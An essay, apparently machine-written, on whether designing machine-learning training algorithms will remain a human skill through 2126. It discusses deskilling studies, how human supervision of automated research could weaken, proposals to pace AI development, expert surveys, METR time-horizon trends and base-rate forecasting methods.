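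The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the patients also changed during the study. Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists, so the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that can't remove every such difference. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and some decline there was likely by chance alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that, after using AI, doctors perform worse without it.

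A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
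|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of assistance harms an expert. They also test a mild form of automation, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves. An engineer who hands over the whole design of an algorithm gets much less practice than these doctors did.

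### Supervising without practising

A company might keep engineers to check the algorithms its design system produces, much as people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. This works only if the engineers can recognise a bad algorithm. Shen and Tamkin raise the same problem for programmers, who may end up supervising code without having learned to find its faults.

Suppose a system submits 1,000 training algorithms a year, of which 50 have a serious hidden fault. An engineer who still builds algorithms catches 40 of the 50. Ten years later, after doing nothing but reviews, the same engineer catches 10. The number of faulty algorithms approved each year has risen from 10 to 40, but the share of approved algorithms that are sound has only fallen from 99% to 96%, so the engineer and the employer may not notice.

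Better systems can make this worse. If only one submission in 200 is faulty, the engineer gets little practice at recognising faults, and the remaining faults are likely to be less obvious. Constant success also encourages the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, calls automation bias. The next generation of supervisors may never have built an algorithm. One researcher Owen interviewed thought that writing the code is what makes later diagnosis possible. If that is right, these supervisors would lack the skill from the start.

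A company could have its engineers build some algorithms without AI, and could plant known faults in the submissions they review to measure how many they catch. Both take time, and people may not cooperate. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The company could also replace skilled reviewers with hidden tests for every algorithm, but such tests can't cover situations that nobody has imagined. The supervisor's judgement matters most in those situations, and mistakes there take longest to discover.

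### Accountability and wages

Customers and courts may want a person to answer for an algorithm that causes harm, because an engineer, unlike a program, can lose a job or a licence. A law could therefore require a named engineer to approve every algorithm that a hospital uses. But an engineer could meet that requirement without knowing how to design an algorithm, by approving whatever passes the automatic tests. To protect the skill, the law would also have to require engineers to show that they can design algorithms themselves.

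Economists offer another reason, comparative advantage, which means that people can have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Say that in one hour a computer can either design 10 training algorithms or screen 1,000 possible drugs, while an engineer can either design 1 algorithm or screen 10 drugs. For each algorithm designed, the computer screens 100 fewer drugs, while the engineer screens only 10 fewer. Total output is therefore highest if the engineer designs and the computer screens, even though the computer designs ten times as fast.

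Comparative advantage implies that people will have work, but not that the work will pay a decent wage. If an hour of computing costs $2, the computer designs an algorithm for 20 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay the engineer more than 20 cents an hour. A severe shortage of computing power would raise that limit. Comparative advantage can also draw people away from algorithm design. If the engineer could screen 500 drugs an hour, it would be best for the engineer to screen drugs and the computer to design algorithms. People will end up doing the work where machines' lead over them is smallest, which for someone in 2126 may be looking after children.

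### Agreements to slow automated research

Governments or companies could also limit automated research before it makes human designers unnecessary. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. By early August, according to the blogger Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed, including Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, who disagree about how far current methods can go. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked for mechanisms that would make it possible to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

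The signatories wanted coordination because a company that slows down alone can lose its position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might each take 8 months to produce a new model with automated research, or 12 months if people check every change to the training algorithm. If both keep the checks, neither falls behind. But each can save four months by dropping them, whatever the other does, so both are likely to drop them.

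The best-known steps since the letter have been voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" but that is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on how capable models may become, based partly on how well they predict text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of his reasons was that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he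 named neither a first limit nor a starting date. OpenAI has also said it will argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

International talks have produced little that could enforce such a limit. According to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a November report from the research project AI100 found that the declarations from AI summits have no legal force and that the United States and China both treat AI as a contest they have to win. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, is more hopeful because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An important weakness of this comparison is that everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, but outsiders would see nothing if an agent redesigned a training algorithm inside a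 company's own data centre. Inspectors could track chips and look for very large training runs, but they would still have trouble telling who, or what, had designed the algorithm.

The effect on human designers would depend on what the rule restricts. A limit on the capability of new models would let companies keep using their existing agents, leaving people only the work those agents can't do. A ban on research into stronger models would stop human designers as well as machines. A rule that a person must approve every change would keep people employed, but mainly as supervisors, and it wouldn't give them the practice they need to supervise. Pachocki's limits are also meant to be temporary, since each would end when developers reached its milestone.

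## When do experts and trend models expect the work to be automated?

Forecasts of when machines will take over AI research run from 2028 to well into the next century. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, so their dates mean little without the exact questions. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and its surveys show how much wording alone can change the answers.

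### Who answered the surveys

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

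Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to their survey. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the results reflect university researchers more than the staff of the companies that build the strongest models. Most respondents were also not forecasting specialists, and only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when machines might match people at everything.

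Each respondent estimated when one of two events would happen. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself part of the role.

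| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the first and second surveys, and by thirteen years between the second and third. ChatGPT came out during the fourteen months between those last two surveys.

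### How thousands of answers become one date

Each survey respondent supplied three points on a probability curve, rather than a single date such as 2047. Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities form and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years form and estimated the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for full automation of labour).

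Grace and colleagues then drew a smooth curve near each person's three points, using the gamma distribution:

f(t) = t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, f(t) is the probability density at that time, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding up f from the survey to any later year gives the probability that the event has happened by then. The researchers averaged all respondents' probabilities for each year and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%.

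For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away on the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away on the fixed-years form. Answers to the 2016 survey also depended on the form. The typical respondent thought 28 of 32 narrow tasks would probably be feasible within ten years on one form, but only 16 on the other (Grace 2017). Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

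A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. These mismatches make little difference to the combined result, much less than the choice of average does.

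Suppose 49 of 100 researchers are sure that full automation will be feasible by 2060, another 49 are sure that it won't be before 2200, and the last two expect it in 2100. The average chance is 49% from 2060, rises to 51% in 2100 and stays there for a century, so the 50% date is 2100. If the last two change their answer to 2150, the 50% date becomes fifty years later, even though the other 98 haven't changed their minds. The real answers were split in a somewhat similar way. When Adamczewski calculated each respondent's chance of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near certainty.

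Adamczewski also tried the median, the middle person's answer for each year, and combined the two events into one forecast:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both events combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation of labour, while Grace and colleagues have 2116.) He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Still, the year 2843 shows how much the mean is affected by a large minority who think the event is centuries away. Individuals also disagreed widely. The middle half of respondents put the chance of the combined event by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%.

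### The date for "AI researcher"

Respondents estimated dates for the automation of four individual occupations, including AI researcher, before estimating one for full automation of labour. The question about AI researchers is the closest in the surveys to one about algorithm design, although the job also includes collecting data, testing models and writing papers.

Grace and colleagues present the dates for this occupation in charts instead of tables. The 2023 chart lists events in order of date, with AI researcher between solving a famous open problem in mathematics (2050) and full automation of labour (2116), so its 50% date lies between those years. On the fixed-probabilities form, the average answer was about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. AI Impacts describes the change as a quarter of a century. AI researcher was also the only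 one of the four occupations that respondents in 2023 expected machines to master sooner than respondents in 2016 had.

Other questions broke the work into smaller pieces. In a preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give 50% dates for several:

- An AI system fine-tunes an open language model from a one-sentence instruction, so that it improves on a chosen benchmark (by 2028).
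- It repeats a published machine-learning study to a recognised standard (2035).
- It takes a one-sentence research question, runs a study and writes a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept (2042).

The fine-tuning task is close to what agents were already doing in PostTrainBench in 2026. In the paper-writing task, a person still supplies the question, so an AI system could do it perfectly without showing that it can choose a problem. That may be one reason respondents expected the whole occupation to take longer to automate than the paper-writing task.

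The AI researchers surveyed may also have had trouble imagining their own replacement. They skipped the question about how many years it would take until AI researchers could be automated more often than any other. When AI Impacts asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics. AI researchers know better than anyone what their work involves, but most people see the difficult parts of their own job more clearly than the difficult parts of a lorry driver's.

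### Sixty-nine years between similar questions

Taken literally, these dates contradict one another. AI research and every other occupation are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, they can do every occupation then too. Yet the date for AI researcher is later than 2047, and the date for all occupations is 69 years later than 2047. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

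AI Impacts gave the two main questions to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But it assigned people at random and each group was large, so a chance difference between the groups is a poor explanation. Most of the gap was also there before any curves were fitted to the answers. In Adamczewski's table of the original answers on the fixed-probabilities form, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for high-level machine intelligence and 70 years for full automation of labour.

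That leaves the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several candidates:

- Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others may have allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse.
- People asked about occupations had just considered a surgeon, a lorry driver and a shop assistant, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
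- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some people may have dated the year when employers would actually replace their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The instruction about disruption is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap by itself, because respondents would have to think a very long interruption of science quite likely. The hard cases seem a better explanation. People asked about "every task" may picture typical tasks, while people who have just named the job they think is hardest to automate will estimate a date for that job. AI Impacts could test this by having half of the task group name the hardest task first. If their dates moved towards 2116, the order of the questions would be responsible.

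For algorithm design, both dates are best read as outer limits. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to be able to do every task, so anyone who expects it in 2047 must expect machines to design training algorithms by then, and possibly decades sooner. The date for full automation of labour is an even looser limit, since it depends on the last occupation to be automated. Adamczewski found that other writers have quoted the date for high-level machine intelligence far more often than the one for full automation, so readers who know only one number from these surveys probably know 2047.

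Both definitions compare machines with human workers, not with teams of people and machines, so neither event would show whether algorithm design still goes better with people involved. In chess, machines outperformed human players years before they outperformed such teams.

### From 16 hours to a year's work

The surveys contain a simple trend forecast, based on past progress rather than opinions about the future. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate in a straight line. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or 2042. Since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, a straight line probably gives too late a date.

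METR's time horizons suggest growth that is much faster than a straight line. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed on, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

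Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A research project that takes one person a year of full-time work comes to about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

How long seven doublings take depends on the period one measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are nearer four months. The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures used 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A rate of 207 days is close to METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The first row of this table applies these rates to the 16-hour figure:

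| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 7.0 | 1.7 years (late 2027) | 2.3 years (mid-2028) | 4.0 years (early 2030) |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 9.0 | 2.2 years (spring 2028) | 3.0 years (spring 2029) | 5.1 years (spring 2031) |
| 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 12.9 | 3.1 years (late 2029) | 4.3 years (early 2031) | 7.3 years (early 2034) |

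The second row uses a higher success rate, because at 50% half of the year-long projects fail and someone has to find out which ones. The third row starts from Naam's rough estimate for OpenAI's agents, and it differs from the other rows partly because human time is counted differently. Still, changing the starting point moves the date by about two to four years, roughly as much as changing the doubling time does.

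Every date in the table depends on the doubling continuing at a steady rate. Spending and computing power have grown quickly throughout the period, and if that growth slows, the horizon may grow more slowly too. But agents could speed up the research that improves them, which would bring the dates forward.

A less obvious assumption is that a 2,000-hour project differs from a METR task only in length. METR's tasks come with a goal and a way to score the result. A researcher who spends a year looking for a better training algorithm has to choose the goal, may not know for months whether the idea works, and may find at the end that the question was a poor one. An agent could have a 2,000-hour horizon for building software to a specification and still be bad at this kind of research.

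The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so when an agent succeeds at nearly everything shorter, the estimate depends on a handful of results. In a hypothetical case where b is 1 and the only informative tasks are five that take a person 32 hours each, an agent that completes two of them has a horizon of 21 hours. Completing three gives a horizon of 48 hours, and completing four gives 128 hours. A single lucky run can therefore more than double the estimate. METR's March 2026 correction to its method had a smaller effect, cutting recent values by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about a month at the fastest rate.

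### Coders, researchers and successors

AI Futures forecasts when an "automated coder", a system that could take over all of an AI company's programming, will arrive. Time horizons on software tasks are fairly direct evidence about this date, but such a system would not necessarily be able to invent algorithms. If the hours divide as Owen's interviews suggested, an automated coder could take over most of the labour of algorithm design, and algorithm design could still count as a skill that only people have.

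In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It gave no probability of reaching that goal, and it has reasons to announce ambitious goals, since they attract staff and investors. OpenAI declared its earlier goal, an automated research intern, met while its agents still often needed help. If it judges the researcher as generously, it could announce success in March 2028 while people still choose which problems to study.

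Jack Clark's forecast sets a stricter condition. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement. The AI would therefore have to do any design work on the successor's training algorithm itself. Of all the current forecasts, this one comes closest to predicting when people will no longer be the only ones who can design learning algorithms. But a system could meet Clark's condition by reusing a human-designed algorithm with a few new settings, which wouldn't show that machines can design algorithms for a fair range of new problems.

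Clark works at Anthropic, where he sees evidence that outsiders don't, but his colleagues expect rapid progress and the company benefits from that expectation. His figure is one person's judgement, and it deserves attention mainly because he attached a number and a date to a clearly described event.

### Forecasts of general AI

Other forecasters predict when general AI, often called AGI, will arrive, though the term has no agreed definition. As of 26 July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters).

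To count as weakly general, a system has to pass a short test of humanlike conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The more demanding question involves a longer conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, exam questions from many subjects, programming problems and using a robot to assemble a model car. Neither question requires a system to design a training algorithm, so a system could meet all the conditions in 2032 and still contribute nothing to AI research. A system could also be an excellent algorithm designer before it can assemble the car.

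The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026, in which AGI means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

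These dates look almost identical to the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, but the condition makes them later than they seem. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. (Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, so this is approximate.) The AI Impacts respondents gave 50% by 2047 to an event that also included physical work. The institute's experts therefore seem to be the more cautious group, even though they answered two and a half years later and after a great deal of progress.

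Readers can also easily mistake what the institute's panel is forecasting. One question asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first presented this as the probability of that scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The share and the probability can differ widely. An expert who is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority will choose it. An expert who sees a 23% chance that all the panellists will choose it, and otherwise expects none to, would give the same answer.

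### Which disagreements are real?

Sorted by event, the main forecasts look like this:

| Event | Forecast | Must machines design training algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028, as a target | Probably, though people might still choose the problems |
| Successor built without people (Clark) | Roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Yes, at least well enough to produce one successor |
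| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | No |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | No |
| Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Yes |
| Every task (AI Impacts, 2023) | 50% by 2047 | Yes |
| AI researcher as an occupation (AI Impacts, 2023) | 50% between 2050 and 2116 | Yes |
| Every occupation (AI Impacts, 2023) | 50% by 2116 | Yes |

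Many of these dates are compatible. Clark's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's could both be right, because an AI system might build its successor in 2028 while AI systems remain worse than a good lawyer or architect for another twenty years. This could happen only if automated AI research doesn't quickly produce systems that are good at everything else.

AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that it would greatly speed up technological progress within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. They were divided on the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was that it had about an even chance of being correct.

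Clark and the AI Impacts respondents who were asked about the occupation of AI researcher both forecast when people would no longer be needed in AI research, but their dates are at least two decades apart. Part of the gap comes from different standards, since Clark requires only that machines manage without people, while AI Impacts required them to be better and cheaper. Timing also explains part of it. The respondents answered in October 2023, before any agent had run a research project from start to finish, and answers for this occupation had already moved by more than twenty years since the previous survey. If AI Impacts asked similar researchers the same question now, the answers would show how much of the gap was due to old information. Any remaining gap would reflect different beliefs about research judgement and the other missing abilities.

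## How far can a forecast reach a hundred years ahead?

Experts and trend models give dates between 2028 and 2116, but the claim about human skill concerns 2126. For only people to be able to design training algorithms then, machines have to fail at it every year until that date, because a design system that works in one year will still work in the next.

### A century of yearly chances

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. The chance S of getting through a century without the event is

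S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₁₀₀)

where h₁ is the rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on. If the rate is always h, this becomes (1 − h)^100. Small rates add up to a lot:

| Hazard rate per year | No automation after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

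Anyone who is 90% sure that people will still be needed to design machine-learning algorithms in 2126 must think that the chance of that need ending averages about 0.1% a year. Even someone who is only 50% sure can't put the average much above 0.7%.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast yearly risks accumulate. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses nuclear war as an example. If the chance of a war is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63.4%. People often get this wrong by adding the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or averaging them, which gives 1%.

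The yearly chance of automation doesn't have to be constant. If it is 10% for ten years and zero for the next ninety, there is a 35% chance of no automation by the end of the century, about the same as if it were 1% every year. So someone who expects a breakthrough by 2036 or not at all can make about the same forecast for 2126 as someone who expects slow, steady progress.

These percentages apply to the claim that only people can do the work. People should be able to improve the result for at least as long, as they did in chess.

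### What the 2023 survey implies for 2126

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the combined forecast gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, which was 93 years away. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of no automation halves every 93 years, so 103 years after the survey it is

0.5^(103/93) = 46%

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. If the chance of each were the same every year, it would be roughly 2.8% a year for high-level machine intelligence and 0.7% for full automation. At the 2.8% rate, the chance that high-level machine intelligence still hasn't arrived by 2126, 103 years after the survey, is 0.5^(103/24), or about 5%.

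The constant rates are only an illustration, because nobody in the survey stated one, but they fit the early part of the forecasts well. The first rate implies a 9.9% chance of full automation by 2037, and the second implies an 11% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The survey's figure was 10% in both cases.

The constant rate fits the later part of the survey forecasts badly. It reaches an 80% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2079, while the curve that Adamczewski recalculated from the survey reaches 80% in 2110. For full automation of labour, the dates are 2239 and 2843. The recalculated curves therefore leave a chance of just under 20% that high-level machine intelligence will not have arrived by 2126, about four times the chance under the constant rate. For full automation, they leave a little under half, which is close to the constant rate's 46%.

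The curves flatten because they average people who disagree. Suppose half of a group puts the hazard rate at 5% a year and the other half puts it at 0.1%. The chance of a century without automation is then 0.6% for the first half and 90% for the second, which averages to 45%. Averaging the two rates first gives 2.55% a year, and a chance of only 8%. In the same way, one person's uncertainty about the rate makes a very long wait more likely than the average rate implies.

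In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2103 between 25% and 100%. The form of the question mattered about as much as this disagreement among respondents. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent expected full automation of labour to become 90% likely after 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it will not have happened by 2123. On the fixed-years form, the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. If the hazard rate then stayed the same, the chance that it will not have happened after a century would be 81%. The gap between 10% and 81% comes mostly from the form of the question and from extrapolating a 50-year answer to 100 years.

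Both events mark only the latest point at which machines would be able to design algorithms without people. If the respondents' beliefs are roughly right, the chance that people are still needed for this work in 2126 should therefore be lower than any of these survey figures.

### Counting only the years so far

A forecaster can also ignore opinions and use only the time that has passed without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. To apply it to AI, a forecaster treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

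The field of AI usually dates its beginning to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. The chance of another hundred years without success is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 170/171 = 71/171 = 42%

since every number between the first and the last cancels out. The length of a trial hardly matters. With months instead of years, the result is 841/2,041, or 41%.

The start date matters much more, and 1987 is a reasonable alternative to 1956. Jürgen Schmidhuber's thesis that year was an early attempt to have programs improve how they learn, which is closer to the present question than AI in general. Starting in 1987 gives 40/140, or 29%.

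Laplace's rule also begins from a very strange assumption, as Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person for the same money or less. He replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N. In the version he uses most, the chance of m more failures after n failures is

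(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. He chose them by looking at how long other ambitious projects had taken. For example, a notable open problem in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. At that rate, 55% of such problems would still be open after a century.

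This table gives the chance of no success between 2026 and 2126. Apart from 1987, the start dates are ones that Davidson considers:

| Start of the count | Failed years | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 21% | 76% |
| 1987, Schmidhuber's thesis | 39 | 29% | 77% |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 42% | 79% |
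| 1945, first digital computer | 81 | 45% | 79% |
| 1650, early attempts to put reasoning into symbols | 376 | 79% | 87% |

When the first-year chance of success is low, the start date matters much less, because failure was to be expected anyway. The hard part is then choosing the first-year chance. Counting from 1956, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 63% chance that the skill remains human for the next century, and 1/1,000 gives 91%. Davidson describes the arguments behind his range for the first-year chance as fairly weak.

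Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, since thousands of people now work on AI and only a handful did in 1956. Davidson also tried counting a trial each time the total amount of work ever done on AI grows by 1%. If that total doubles in six years, those years contain about 70 trials. He also tried counting growth in the computing power used for the largest training run. His central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted work, and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining all three, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

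In 2021, Davidson's method gave about an 80% chance that general AI would not exist in 2100. This differs so much from the survey mainly because he left out any evidence of how close researchers were to building it. He wanted a starting point that other evidence could then change.

### What partial automation should change

By that way of counting, 1966 and 2026 are the same, because machines designed no training algorithms without people in either year. But in 2026 agents rewrite training code, run experiments and sometimes beat the original method. To account for this, a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely such results are if full automation is near than if it is far away.

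For example, take the group split between 5% and 0.1% a year, and suppose that the achievements of 2026 are four times as likely if the higher rate is right. The odds on the higher rate then go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the chance of no automation by 2126 falls from 45% to

0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 90% = 19%

If the achievements are only 1.5 times as likely, the estimate falls to about 37%. The estimate depends on that ratio, which nobody has measured. One reason to keep the ratio low is that the programming profession grew for decades after compilers arrived. But today's agents do some of the work at every stage, including proposing ideas, while a compiler worked on only one, which is a reason to set the ratio higher.

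Davidson also considers models in which several steps must succeed in order. The chance of finishing in a given year is then tiny at first, rises to a peak and slowly declines. If agents have completed some of the steps, the yearly chance over the next few decades should be higher than the average since 1956. But if the last step is research judgement and people have hardly started on it, we can infer little from the completed steps about how long it will take.

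### The record of long-range forecasts

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. His main finding in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* was that we can learn very little from past forecasts. Most gave no probabilities, hardly any included a simple method for comparison, and even the best-known projects apparently had no plan to check their results.

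Some forecasts were precise enough to judge. One made in 1980 was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Others were too vague. One made in 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from many menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. The claim that algorithm design will remain a human skill is just as vague until somebody specifies a test for it.

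Tetlock and colleagues have better data, though not much of it. In 1988 and 1997, they collected forecasts from 13 and 34 people about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast as

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

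Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons, where specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. It did not help with borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and, at least over five years, underestimated how many borders would change.

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, and they grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If the border errors kept growing in a straight line, after roughly 45 years forecasters would do worse than if they always answered 50%. A line fitted to 25 years of data can't establish that, and sensible forecasters would move towards 50% before it happened. But the extrapolation gives some idea of how far a century is beyond anything researchers have tested.

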